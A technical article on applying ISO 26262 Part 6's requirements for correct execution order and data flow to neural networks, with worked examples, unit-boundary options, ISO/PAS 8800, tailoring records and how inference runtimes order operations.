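# Execution order and data flow in neural network software units under ISO 26262

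## Software units in ISO 26262 and the computation inside a neural network

ISO 26262 is the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of those systems, such as a brake controller that fails to respond. Part 6 of the standard covers software. Its requirements include running the functions inside a piece of software in the correct order and ensuring correct data flow, which means that values get from where the program writes them to where it reads them. Both requirements are easier to picture in code that a programmer has written function by function than in a neural network, whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers who want to use a neural network in a safety-related system have to work out what the two requirements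 mean for it.

### The standard, its levels and its units

The current Part 6 is from the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. It covers hazards caused by system malfunctions but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed.

How strictly the standard applies depends on the hazard. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: the severity of the possible injuries (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could do harm (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to control the outcome (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022),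 a software vendor's handbook, reproduces the lookup table, and adding the three numbers gives the same result for every cell. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. For example, an event that could kill, occurs in an everyday driving situation, and leaves little chance for anyone to avert it scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is rated ASIL D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the safety goal addressing the event takes on its ASIL, and the safety requirements derived from that goal inherit it.

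Part 6 then moves from software safety requirements (Clause 6) to architecture (Clause 7) and the design and implementation of software units (Clause 8). Clauses 9 to 11 cover verification of the units, of their integration and of the complete embedded software. Coders Kitchen's *What is a software unit* quotes the standard's definition, under which a unit is atomic and separately testable, making it the smallest part of the architecture that engineers can test on its own. One or more units make up a software component. The definition doesn't set a maximum size for a unit or specify how it is produced. Salay and colleagues, however, distinguish a programmed component, which someone implements in a programming language by hand or with a code generator, from a machine learning component, which is a trained model.

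### Eight properties and ten principles

Clause 8.4.5 of the 2018 edition contains the requirement at issue. It obliges developers to apply design principles so that the source code of their units achieves eight properties:

- (a) correct order of execution of the functions and subprograms inside a unit, following the software architectural design;
- (b) consistent interfaces between units;
- (c) correct data flow and control flow, both inside units and from one to another (control flow is the path that execution takes through branches, loops and calls);
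- (d) simplicity;
- (e) readability and comprehensibility;
- (f) robustness, so that the unit copes with abnormal inputs and conditions;
- (g) suitability for later modification;
- (h) verifiability.

Property (a) ties the correct order to the architectural design, so an order is right or wrong only relative to what a designer has specified. Property (a) applies only within a unit, whereas (c) also covers what passes between units.

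Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, divide the properties into two groups. The first three are meant to keep faults out of the program, and the other five to make the implementation easier for people to interpret, though robustness fits a little oddly in the second group. Ansys makes a similar division when it rates its SCADE tool, which generates code from graphical models. It rates the tool as automating the work on (a), (b), (c) and (h), and as only reducing it for the rest. This is a vendor's assessment of its own product, but the division is plausible, because a program can trace the order in which functions run and where values go, while a person has to judge whether a design is simple.

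Table 6 of the 2018 edition lists the ten design principles meant to produce these properties. In the ratings, ++ means "highly recommended" and + means "recommended".

| | Principle | What it guards against in ordinary code | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | One entry and one exit point in subprograms and functions | An early exit that skips the rest of a function | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
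| 1b | No dynamic objects or variables, or else online test during their creation | Asking for memory while driving and not getting it | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Initialization of variables | Reading whatever the memory held before | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1d | No multiple use of variable names | Confusing two variables that share a name | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1e | Avoid global variables or else justify their usage | Values that any function can overwrite | + | + | ++ | ++ |
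| 1f | Restricted use of pointers | Reaching memory through a wrong address | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1g | No implicit type conversions | A fraction silently cut down to a whole number | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1h | No hidden data flow or control flow | Effects that a reader of the code cannot see | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1i | No unconditional jumps | Execution leaping to an arbitrary line | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
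| 1j | No recursions | A function calling itself until memory runs out | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The principles are less binding than the properties. In the standard's tables, entries numbered 1a, 1b and so on are alternatives. Developers choose an appropriate combination, should prefer entries with a higher rating, and must give a rationale for why their selection meets the requirement. So a team that drops a principle has to explain how it achieves the properties without it. The properties are part of the requirement itself, and the standard allows a team to depart from a requirement in only two ways. The team can tailor the requirement, which means omitting or adapting it for a given case and recording the justification, or it can give a rationale for why the non-compliance is acceptable, which then has to pass an evaluation under Part 2, on safety management.

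The 2018 edition already allows for this kind of tailoring where software fits Clause 8 badly. According to a footnote to Table 6, seven of the ten principles may not apply to graphical modelling notations, in which engineers draw block diagrams. The other three are initialization, the ban on hidden flow and the ban on recursion. ISO also notes that all phases of software development, including Clause 8, may need tailoring for assembly language, which programmers use for code close to the hardware. This flexibility has limits, since in the same part ISO accepts agile development methods but rules out using them as a reason to omit safety measures. In 2024, ISO published a separate specification for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, that tailors ISO 26262.

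Clause numbers can mislead because much of the literature on machine learning and ISO 26262 predates the second edition, published in December 2018. Salay and Czarnecki finished their assessment in August of that year and cite the 2011 edition, where the eight properties are in 8.4.4 and the ten principles in Table 8. The new edition still uses the old numbers, but for different content. Table 8 now contains methods for deriving test cases, and the old 8.4.5 was a requirement on verifying the unit design. The reverse mistake is also possible, since AbsInt, a maker of code analysis tools, uses "Table 6" in the 2011 sense, for methods of verifying the architecture. The changes in wording are small. The last property was "testability" and is now "verifiability", and "limited use of pointers" has become "restricted use".

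### What goes wrong in a programmed unit

For example, a unit that warns the driver when the car ahead is too close might run every 20 ms and consist of three functions. The first reads the raw distance from a sensor, the second corrects it for a known sensor error, and the third raises an alert if the corrected distance is less than 40 m. The functions pass their results through shared variables.

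Suppose a change to the code puts the comparison first. The program still compiles and runs, and each of the three functions still works correctly. But the comparison reads the previous cycle's corrected distance from the shared variable, because the new one has not been computed yet. If the gap is closing at 30 m/s, it has shrunk by 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 m since that cycle.

| Time | Actual distance | Compared value, correct order | Alert | Compared value, comparison first | Alert |
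|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40.9 m | 40.9 m | no | 41.5 m | no |
| 20 ms | 40.3 m | 40.3 m | no | 40.9 m | no |
| 40 ms | 39.7 m | 39.7 m | yes | 40.3 m | no |
| 60 ms | 39.1 m | 39.1 m | yes | 39.7 m | yes |

The alert comes one cycle late. If the correction also runs before the read, the whole sequence is reversed, the compared value is two cycles old, and the error doubles to 1.2 m. Whether an error of 0.6 m matters depends on the margin in the limit. The same mistake produces a larger error in a slower unit, reaching 3 m with a cycle of 100 ms.

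The fault is hard to detect by testing. Tests of the individual functions pass, and so does a test of the whole unit with a stationary target, because the distance from the previous cycle then equals the current one. Only a test that uses a moving target and checks the timing of the alert would catch it. This is largely why execution order should be treated as a property of the design and checked there, rather than left to testing.

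The order matters in this unit because each function needs the result of the one before. A fourth function that only counted cycles for a diagnostic log could run at any point without harm, because it would neither use nor change the distance. The shared variables make it possible to run the functions in the wrong order. If the programmer had instead passed the output of the read directly to the correction, and the output of the correction directly to the comparison, the comparison could not have started before the other two had finished. This is one way principles 1e and 1h, on global variables and hidden flow, support property (a).

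A data-flow fault can occur even when the execution order is right. Suppose the correction subtracts a temperature-dependent offset, which the code sets only when the temperature sensor delivers a valid reading. If there is no valid reading in the first cycles after a cold start, the correction subtracts a variable that has not been set. In a language such as C, that variable can contain whatever bits were already in memory. If those bits represent −20 m, a car 35 m ahead appears to be 55 m away and no alert sounds. The leftover value may be harmless on the next start, so the fault is hard to reproduce. Principle 1c, initialization of variables, addresses this fault. An analysis tool can often find it without running the program, by looking for a path on which the variable is read before it is written.

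A third variant involves control flow. If the reading function reports a sensor error and the unit exits early, the comparison never runs and the alert keeps its previous state. The boundaries between the properties are not sharp in such cases. AbsInt, for example, counts control-flow and data-flow errors under robustness, together with division by zero.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of nodes, also called artificial neurons. Each node takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The nodes form layers, and in the simplest kind of network each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.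 Inference means running a trained network on an input to get an output.

The following network is far too small for any real task, but it has all of these parts. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has one hidden layer with three nodes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x2)

y = h1 + 2·h2 − h3

The output node y applies no ReLU, so it can be negative. A line of ordinary code after the network raises an alert if y > 0.

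For the input (1, 0.5), the first node computes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the second computes 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the third passes on 0.5. None of these is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The output is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the alert sounds.

For the input (0.5, 0), the three sums are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. ReLU changes the −0.5 to zero, so the output is 0.5 and there is an alert. For (0.5, 0.5), the sums are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the output is −0.5 and there is no alert. Without ReLU, both inputs would give −0.5, because the formulas would reduce to y = 3·x1 − 2, which does not depend on x2. In general, layers of weighted sums with nothing in between reduce to one weighted sum. The simple function in each node allows a network to represent anything more complicated.

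The weights here are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic easy. In a real network they come from training, which starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks that recognise objects in camera images often have millions of weights. The small network has 13 weights and constants, three for each hidden node and four for the output node, and some of them are zero.

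The program that carries out inference depends on very little of this. It goes through the nodes, multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and stores the results. With other values for the 13 numbers, the same code computes a different function and raises the alert for different inputs. Salay and colleagues make this point about deep networks, which have many layers. Such a network has an architecture in the sense of layers and connections, but they regard it as a generic execution layer because training implements the required function. In the distance check, a reviewer can trace the line that subtracts the offset to a requirement, but no requirement specifies h2 or the factor of 2 that the output node applies to it.

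## Treating the whole network as one unit

Property (a) concerns the order of functions inside a unit, so how it applies depends on where the architect draws the unit's boundary. The boundary is easy to draw for the distance check, because someone designed its three functions to produce one warning together. For a network, the architect could draw the boundary in several places, and ISO 26262 doesn't specify which.

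### Four places to draw the boundary

In the small network, the smallest possible unit is a single node, which would give four units. Inside each hidden node, the weighted sum must come before ReLU. If the program applied ReLU before adding the constant, h2 would be ReLU(0.5) − 1 = −0.5 instead of 0 for the input (0.5, 0). The output would drop from 0.5 to −0.5, and the alert would not sound.

If each layer is a unit, there are two units. The hidden layer has to run before the output layer, but that order is now between units, so it comes under property (c) and the architectural design instead of property (a). Inside the hidden layer, no node needs another node's result, so there is no order to specify.

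If the whole network is one unit, both of these orders disappear from the architecture. One function takes x1 and x2 and returns y. The function still has to run before the line that compares y with 0, but that line is outside the unit.

For larger networks, an architect could make a fourth choice and treat each sub-network that performs a separate task as a unit. Many networks for camera images have several of these smaller sub-networks, called heads, for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and finding lane markings. The heads all use the same long list of intermediate numbers, which a shared part of the network, called the backbone, computes from the image.

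Engineers can specify and test a good unit on its own, and can trace its failures to a cause. ISO 26262 requires the first two properties. Its definition of a unit includes separate testability, and a requirement that Salay and Czarnecki reproduce from the 2011 edition (8.4.3) calls for a specification of each unit's functional behaviour and internal design, detailed enough for someone to implement the unit. The practical reason for keeping units small is that their failures are easier to trace.

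| Unit | Can engineers specify it? | Can they test it alone? | Does a failure point to a cause? | Order inside the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | In part, through requirements on its output | Yes | Only to the network as a whole | None in the design |
| Detection head | Its output in part, its input hardly | Only with numbers from its own backbone | Sometimes | None in the design |
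| Layer | Only its arithmetic | Yes, against a recalculation | To the code, not to the training | None between its nodes |
| Node | Only its arithmetic | Yes, against a recalculation | To the code, not to the training | Sum before ReLU |

Layers and nodes are less suitable as units than they appear in this table. Engineers can write down that h2 should equal ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), but they get this formula from the weights of the trained network. If training produced a bad weight, the formula contains it too, and the test passes. Such a test can find a mistake in the code that does the arithmetic, but it can't show whether h2 is what the network needs for correct alerts, because nobody has specified what h2 is for.

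A formula taken from the weights can also become outdated when the network is retrained. Suppose training had doubled h2's weights and constant, and the output node multiplied h2 by 1 instead of 2. Since ReLU(2s) = 2·ReLU(s), the network would give the same output for every input, but h2 would be twice as large wherever it is not zero. A test with fixed expected values for h2 would then fail even though the network's behaviour had not changed. More generally, Salay and colleagues write that retraining on slightly different data can change the inner structure arbitrarily, and that even the same data can lead to networks that differ greatly inside but behave much alike.

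Developers do test layers, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a study of unit testing in open-source deep learning projects, found that layers had more unit tests than any other type of unit, and that layers and utility functions together accounted for over 70% of the unit tests. But the layer category included both checks of a single layer's output and checks that the whole network's results were in an expected range. *DeepKnowledge* (2024), which proposes a testing method for deep networks, warns against taking the analogy with code too far and calls it inaccurate to compare neurons to statements or layers to execution paths.

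The detection head is the strongest alternative to the whole network as the software unit. Requirements apply to its output, such as the positions of pedestrians, but its input consists of intermediate numbers with no specified meaning. If the team retrains the backbone, those numbers change and earlier test results for the head no longer apply. A team can avoid this by freezing the backbone, which means keeping its weights fixed while training the heads. Treating the head as a unit makes faults only slightly easier to locate. If the lane head works on an image and the pedestrian head fails, the pedestrian head appears to be at fault, but the backbone may have discarded details that only pedestrian detection needs.

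### The argument for a single function

The case for drawing the boundary around the whole network has seven steps:

1. Property (a) has something to check only if the unit contains at least two designed functions.
2. Since a unit has to be separately testable, a sensible boundary encloses the smallest part that engineers can test against a requirement.
3. Requirements on a trained network describe its output for a given input. They do not describe its hidden nodes or layers.
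4. The smallest part that engineers can test against a requirement is therefore the whole network, or one head together with the backbone that feeds it.
5. This unit contains a single designed function, so the design contains no order that could be wrong.
6. The nodes still have to wait for their inputs. In exact arithmetic, every order that respects this gives the same output, and making the nodes wait is the job of the inference code, the program that runs the trained network.
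7. Property (a) therefore has nothing to check in the trained model, but it applies in full to the inference code and to the ordinary software around the network.

Step 5 alone could also be used to dismiss a real ordering fault. A programmer could put the distance check's read, correction and comparison into one large function, call it a unit and declare that it has no internal order, but the alert would still come a cycle late if the comparison ran first. The argument works for the network because of steps 3 and 6. Nobody gave h1, h2 and h3 separate tasks, and no legal order of computing them is better than another, whereas the designer of the distance check gave each function its own task and intended a particular sequence.

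Even then, the fault from the distance check can return in the inference code. Suppose the code computes y before it has updated h2, and the input changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). The correct new output is 1, which raises the alert. With the old h2 of 0, the output is 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 0.5 = 0, and there is no alert. The weights are fine, but the program has run in the wrong order. Salay and colleagues likewise classify a similar case, in which a neuron randomly changes its connections during operation, as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, even though it looks specific to machine learning.

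A team could claim compliance, on the grounds that a unit with one function can't run its functions in the wrong order. Or it could record that it has tailored property (a) for the model and applies it to the inference code instead. The compliance claim is logically defensible, but a reader of the safety documents might think that someone had checked an order and found it correct. Tailoring is clearer, because the team then has to record where the check takes place.

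### What a large unit costs

A whole network is awkward to treat as one unit. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 calls for components of restricted size with high cohesion, where everything inside a component serves one purpose. These rules help people understand a complex system piece by piece. A network has millions of weights and no specified inner parts, so reviewers have very little to divide up, and even its complexity is hard to judge.

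Salay and Czarnecki quantified the loss by assessing which of the standard's verification methods (such as reviews and code analysis) and testing methods remain usable for an implementation that lacks a specification or that people can't interpret. They counted a highly recommended method twice as heavily as a recommended one and averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
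|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The second row is the best case for a network that a team treats as a single function. Nearly all testing methods still apply, because they need only inputs and expected outputs, but about three quarters of verification methods don't. Networks that recognise objects usually fall short of this case, since nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. If there is no specification and people can't read the implementation, a method must work under both conditions, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods could apply. With a partial specification, the shares fall somewhere in between. These are shares of methods, however, and some methods find far more faults than others.

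Engineers also learn less from a failed test of a network. When the distance check gives a late alert, an engineer can look for the function that ran too early. When a network misses a pedestrian, the cause could be in the training data, the training procedure, the choice of network or the inference code, and an engineer can't tell which from the failure alone.

Teams can limit the drawbacks of this approach by giving the network less to do. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate under which engineers should program any safety requirement they can fully specify. They consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" programmable with suitable sensors and signal processing, unlike the same requirement for pedestrians. If one component must meet both requirements, they suggest considering a split into a programmed part and a learned part. Properties (a) and (c) then apply in the usual way to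 the programmed part.

At the other extreme, an end-to-end system uses a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Here, the argument for treating a network as a single function would make the entire driving software one unit. Salay and colleagues conclude that such a system has no unit level in the conventional sense and recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage this design. They would allow machine learning only inside individual components, with a programmed architecture connecting them. This is a sensible limit on the single-function argument, which is much easier to defend for a network with one narrow task and a clear output.

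### What ISO/PAS 8800 provides

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a type of document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard. Despite the name, readers have to buy it, as Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) note in their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*.

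Three places in the document bear on the choice of unit:

- Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, ISO divides it into a general part, a part on Part 4 of ISO 26262 (the system level) and a part, C.3, on tailoring Part 6. C.3 takes up about six of the annex's seven pages.
- Annex F covers the identification of software units in systems based on neural networks. It is about three pages long.
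- G.2.2 in the draft covers the identification of software units in AI architectures. It takes up a page at most and belongs to a part on analysing such architectures.

All three annexes are informative, so they contain guidance but no requirements. The free previews include their titles but not their text, so they don't show whether Annex F recommends the whole network, the layer or something else as the unit, or what C.3 does with the eight properties. The argument for a single function therefore has to rest on the wording of ISO 26262 and on how networks compute. A team with a copy of ISO/PAS 8800 should compare its own unit boundary with Annex F before relying on that argument.

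According to the document's public introduction, ISO considers detailed requirements on process or product impossible for now, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument, a reasoned case that a particular system is safe enough, for each project. It also allows for AI technology simple enough that applying ISO 26262 is sufficient.

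*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a system that estimates the charge of a car battery. It explains that, under the specification, an AI component is either a pre- or post-processing component or an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights and settings. A pre-processing component that doesn't use AI stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system. This division fits a boundary around the whole network because it keeps the network and its weights together in one model. However, it doesn't show that the network is a single software unit, because an AI model in this sense need not be one.

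*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the overall effect of ISO/PAS 8800 as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools. One would expect this shift if the network has no specified parts inside, because the effort then moves to what shaped the weights. The paper also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into performance targets for the AI component, and that no such breakdown exists for cars that drive themselves under some conditions. Without these targets, a network would fail the specification test even when treated as one unit.

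Practice is still unsettled. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed practitioners and researchers in two rounds and found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies mostly had no formal framework for conforming to it. The first round had only twelve interviews, so the finding is only an indication of practice across the industry.

### "Not applicable" or still relevant

Marking properties (a) and (c) as not applicable to neural networks would be simpler, and parts of the literature seem to support this. Salay and colleagues reviewed 75 software techniques in the first edition of Part 6, of which 34 apply at the unit level. They sorted these 34 by whether they work for machine learning as they are, need adapting, or don't apply. Roughly 14 of them (about 40%) don't apply, including the ban on multiple use of variable names, because a trained model has no variable names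 in the relevant sense. Walk-throughs, in which people read the implementation together, need adapting. Fault injection works as it is, because engineers can break links or change weights at random and observe the effect.

The figure is about techniques, however, and the purpose of a technique can still be relevant when the technique itself doesn't apply. Salay and colleagues attribute the problem to a bias towards imperative languages such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands. The same bias would cause problems for other mature styles of programming. The researchers recommend that the standard base its requirements on the intent of a technique instead of its details.

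A year later, Salay and Czarnecki applied this thinking to the clause with the eight properties. They judged all eight relevant to machine learning, but the ten design principles a poor fit. In their view, there are no generally accepted and documented principles for achieving the properties in a trained model. Their summary table marks the clause "not applicable", but the reason it gives, the bias towards imperative programming, concerns the principles rather than the properties.

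Their position is the better starting point, although they argue it only briefly and not property by property. Property (a) is meant to prevent functions from using values that aren't ready. The missed alert with the old h2 shows that this can still happen when a network runs. Marking the property "not applicable" would remove the check as well as the wording. But calling it "relevant" is too broad if that suggests someone should specify an order for the nodes inside the model.

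A more recent list comes from exida, a company that assesses and certifies safety-related products. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025) lists seven traditional techniques that are not directly applicable to typical AI models and gives the aim of each. The last column, added here, gives the obstacle to applying each technique inside a network.

| Technique | Aim | Obstacle inside a network |
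|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to the implementation | Confirm that the software fulfils every requirement | No requirement belongs to a particular node or weight |
| Code coverage analysis | Find missing requirements and unintended functions | The same code runs whatever the weights are |
| Static code analysis | Confirm that the code follows the coding standard | Weights are numbers, not code |
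| Statement and branch testing | Run every line at least once in testing | A few inputs can run nearly every line |
| Unit testing | Confirm that the building blocks behave as expected | Nodes and layers have no specified behaviour |
| Module testing | Confirm the same for larger blocks | Groups of layers have none either |
| Testing at internal interfaces | Confirm the correct flow of information between components | Nobody has specified what the values between layers mean |

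O'Brien's entry for unit testing on this list refers to the building blocks of the software, and the blocks inside a network have no expected behaviour to test. If the whole network is the block, a team can test it through its inputs and outputs, and the argument for a single function depends on this testing. The last technique aims for correct flow of information, which is close to property (c). A team cannot check the meaning of the information passed between layers, but it can do so where the network receives its input and delivers its output.

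### The tailoring record and the next edition

Because ISO 26262 accepts tailoring only with a recorded justification, the argument has to appear in the project's documents in a form that an assessor can challenge. For the small network, the record for property (a) could contain:

- **Boundary.** The unit is the function from x1 and x2 to y, including its 13 weights and constants. The comparison of y with 0 is a separate piece of ordinary code.
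- **Reason.** The design specifies no functions inside this unit, and the order of the nodes cannot change the output as long as each node waits for its inputs. The record should state any limit on this claim, such as the effects of rounding.
- **Remaining fault.** The program could read a hidden value before updating it. The team checks for this in the inference code, where property (a) applies without tailoring.
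- **Replacement evidence.** The record names the tests of the network's overall behaviour and the requirements behind them.
- **Validity.** New weights call for new behavioural tests. A new compiler, library or processor also calls for new checks of the inference code.

An assessor should read the entry on the remaining fault most closely. A record that explains only why nodes have no fixed order would justify dropping the requirement for the model, but would leave no one responsible for the original danger. The same applies to property (c), whose record also has to cover the connections to other units. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a team also justify its choice of model whenever the model is harder to interpret than the task requires, but this is not part of ISO 26262.

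O'Brien describes ISO/PAS 8800 as open-ended, in that companies can develop their own techniques but the industry hasn't agreed on how to show that they have reduced the risk enough. Two project teams could therefore draw different boundaries around similar networks and both have a reasonable case.

The third edition of ISO 26262 may narrow the choice. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing and certification company UL, reported plans to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800, with publication expected in 2027. *Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, gives a later timetable, with the second draft in the last quarter of 2026, the draft for a formal international vote in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Part 6 drew about 300 comments on the first draft, more than any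 other part, and Omnex still lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to close. *Road vehicles*, the entry for the new Part 6 from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a working draft in a project that began in October 2024.

ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, about fourteen months after publication. ISO is developing a successor series, with one part planned for general requirements that apply to any AI technology and further parts for more detail on methods such as machine learning. As of December 2026, a team that tailors property (a) for a neural network still has to do so against the 2018 edition of Part 6, and it may need to review its record when the new texts appear.

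## Why the nodes have no fixed execution order

The tailoring record for property (a) depends on the claim that the order in which the nodes run can't change the output as long as each node waits for its inputs. A short proof shows this under a few assumptions. Real inference code breaks some of them, often to save memory, so a team has to check them before relying on the claim.

### The network as a computation graph

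A computation graph represents a network as operations joined by arrows. In the small network, an arrow from h1 to y means that y uses the result of h1, so h1 has to run first. Arrows also lead from h2 and h3 to y, but none join the three hidden nodes to each other. The inputs and weights are available from the start and don't restrict the order.

One operation must run before another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. If no path connects them, they can run in either order or at the same time. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs, such as h1 and y, but not others, such as h1 and h2. In a partial order, nothing comes before itself, and if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. A topological order is a list of all the operations in which each one comes after every operation it depends on. Such a list exists exactly when the arrows form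 no cycle.

The four nodes in the small network can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. An ordering is legal only if y comes last, and the three hidden nodes before it can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The other 18 orderings compute y before at least one of its inputs is ready.

A layer of 64 independent nodes can legally run in any of 64! orderings, or about 1.3 × 10^89. If another 64 nodes follow and each needs every result of the first layer, the whole first layer must run before any of them, so only about one in 2.4 × 10^37 orderings of the 128 nodes is legal.

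The count also depends on how finely the graph divides the work. For the small network:

| One operation per | Operations | Orderings | Legal orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or ReLU | 7 | 5,040 | 90 |
| Node | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Layer | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Many networks have only one legal order for executing their layers. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of LeNet-5, a small image network whose layers form a single chain. Another network in the paper splits into two branches of two layers each, which then rejoin. The four layers in the branches can run in six different orders.

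### Why every legal order gives the same output

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The arrows form no cycle.
- The program writes each value once per run and doesn't change it afterwards.
- Operations have no side effects, so each one does nothing except produce its own result.
- Each result depends only on the operation's inputs and weights, and not on any state that it shares with other operations or runs.
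- The arithmetic is exact.

Here, a result is correct if it equals the value that the network's formulas give. The proof is by induction along a topological order of the operations. The first operation's result is correct, and if all results so far are correct, the next one is too.

Because the list is in topological order, the first operation reads only inputs and weights. These are the same in every order, so its result is correct. Now suppose that the first k results are correct. Any results the next operation uses are among those k, and nothing has changed them since they were computed, so its result is also correct. By induction, every result is correct, including the output. The formulas don't depend on the order of the list, so any other topological order gives the same output.

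The proof also covers operations that run at the same time. If each operation starts only after the ones it needs have finished, listing the operations by starting time gives a topological order. Exact arithmetic matters only inside an operation, because a processor that rounds can get a slightly different sum when it adds the same terms in a different order.

Most of these assumptions are also rules of ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common file format for trained networks. An ONNX graph must be free of cycles and describe a computation without side effects, and every result in it must have a unique name. ONNX defines a model for inference as a stateless function, with a possible exception for random-number generation. Execution order can matter in that case, since swapping two operations that draw from the same generator changes which number each one gets.

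However, these rules apply to the model, not to the program that runs it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks, also notes that ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise definition of what a file computes. The proof therefore shows that order doesn't matter for a given graph, but not that two tools will interpret the same file as the same graph.

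### How tools choose an order

A model file has to list its operations in some sequence, and ONNX requires a topological order, in which no operation uses the output of a later one. ONNX calls these operations nodes, although a single node often computes a whole layer. A file for the small network could list h1, h2, h3, y or h3, h1, h2, y and describe the same model. ONNX also does not specify how a program should run the graph.

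Gauffriau and colleagues take the same position on NNEF, a text-based alternative to ONNX. They think the order of lines in the file should not impose a single execution order when several are valid. They express this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the available values. An operation can run once all the values it needs have tokens, so the net allows exactly the valid execution orders.

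The order is therefore set at a later stage. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of detail for describing a network in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. SL0 consists of mathematical formulas, SL1 adds number formats, SL2 adds an explicit order for all elementary operations, and SL3 adds how the hardware carries them out. They place ONNX at SL0. The order of the list in the model file isn't binding, so a team that wants to document the order of the operations has to get it from the generated code or the settings of the runtime (the program that executes the model).

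nnfw's *Executors*, which documents one such runtime, describes the basic procedure. The runtime marks the inputs as ready, runs an operation whose inputs are all ready, marks its result as ready, and repeats this until no operations are left. nnfw's linear executor works out a sequence once, when it compiles the model, and always follows it. The dataflow executor picks any ready operation while the network is running, and the parallel executor can run several at once. Only the linear executor is official, while the other two are experimental.

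Microsoft's ONNX Runtime gives users more choice over execution order. Its *Thread management* documentation states that it runs operations one after another by default, and that a parallel mode usually speeds up models with many branches. *Session options*, in Mintlify's hosted copy of the documentation, also lists a setting that replaces the default topological order with a priority-based one.

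Developers choose among the legal orders to improve speed and memory use, not to change what the network computes. One update to ONNX Runtime moved operations that only read an array's shape to directly after the operation that produces the array, so that the program could free the array's memory sooner. PyTorch Inductor, a compiler for neural networks, also reorders operations by default to reduce peak memory. *Peak-Memory Schedules You Can Trust* (2026) found that the standard order was already optimal for most inference graphs, but that a better order reduced peak memory by 10.0% on DeepLabV3, a network with branches. According to *OLLA* (2022), finding the best order for an arbitrary graph is NP-complete, so no known method finds one quickly for every large graph. Tools can use approximate methods instead, and a new version of a tool may choose a different legal order for an unchanged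 model.

Compilers also change the graph itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes how frameworks fuse layers, merging them into one operation to save time or memory. In the small network, a compiler could fuse each weighted sum with its ReLU and then compute all three hidden nodes in one matrix multiplication. The sum still has to come before ReLU, but this order is now inside the code of the fused operation.

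If b needs a, and c needs both a and b, a compiler can't merge a with c, because the merged operation and b would each need the other's output. Sources disagree on how much merging happens by default. ONNX Runtime's own guide gives the highest optimisation level as the default, while the Mintlify copy gives a basic level, which doesn't include fusion according to its list of levels. A team should set the level explicitly so that it knows which graph it has tested.

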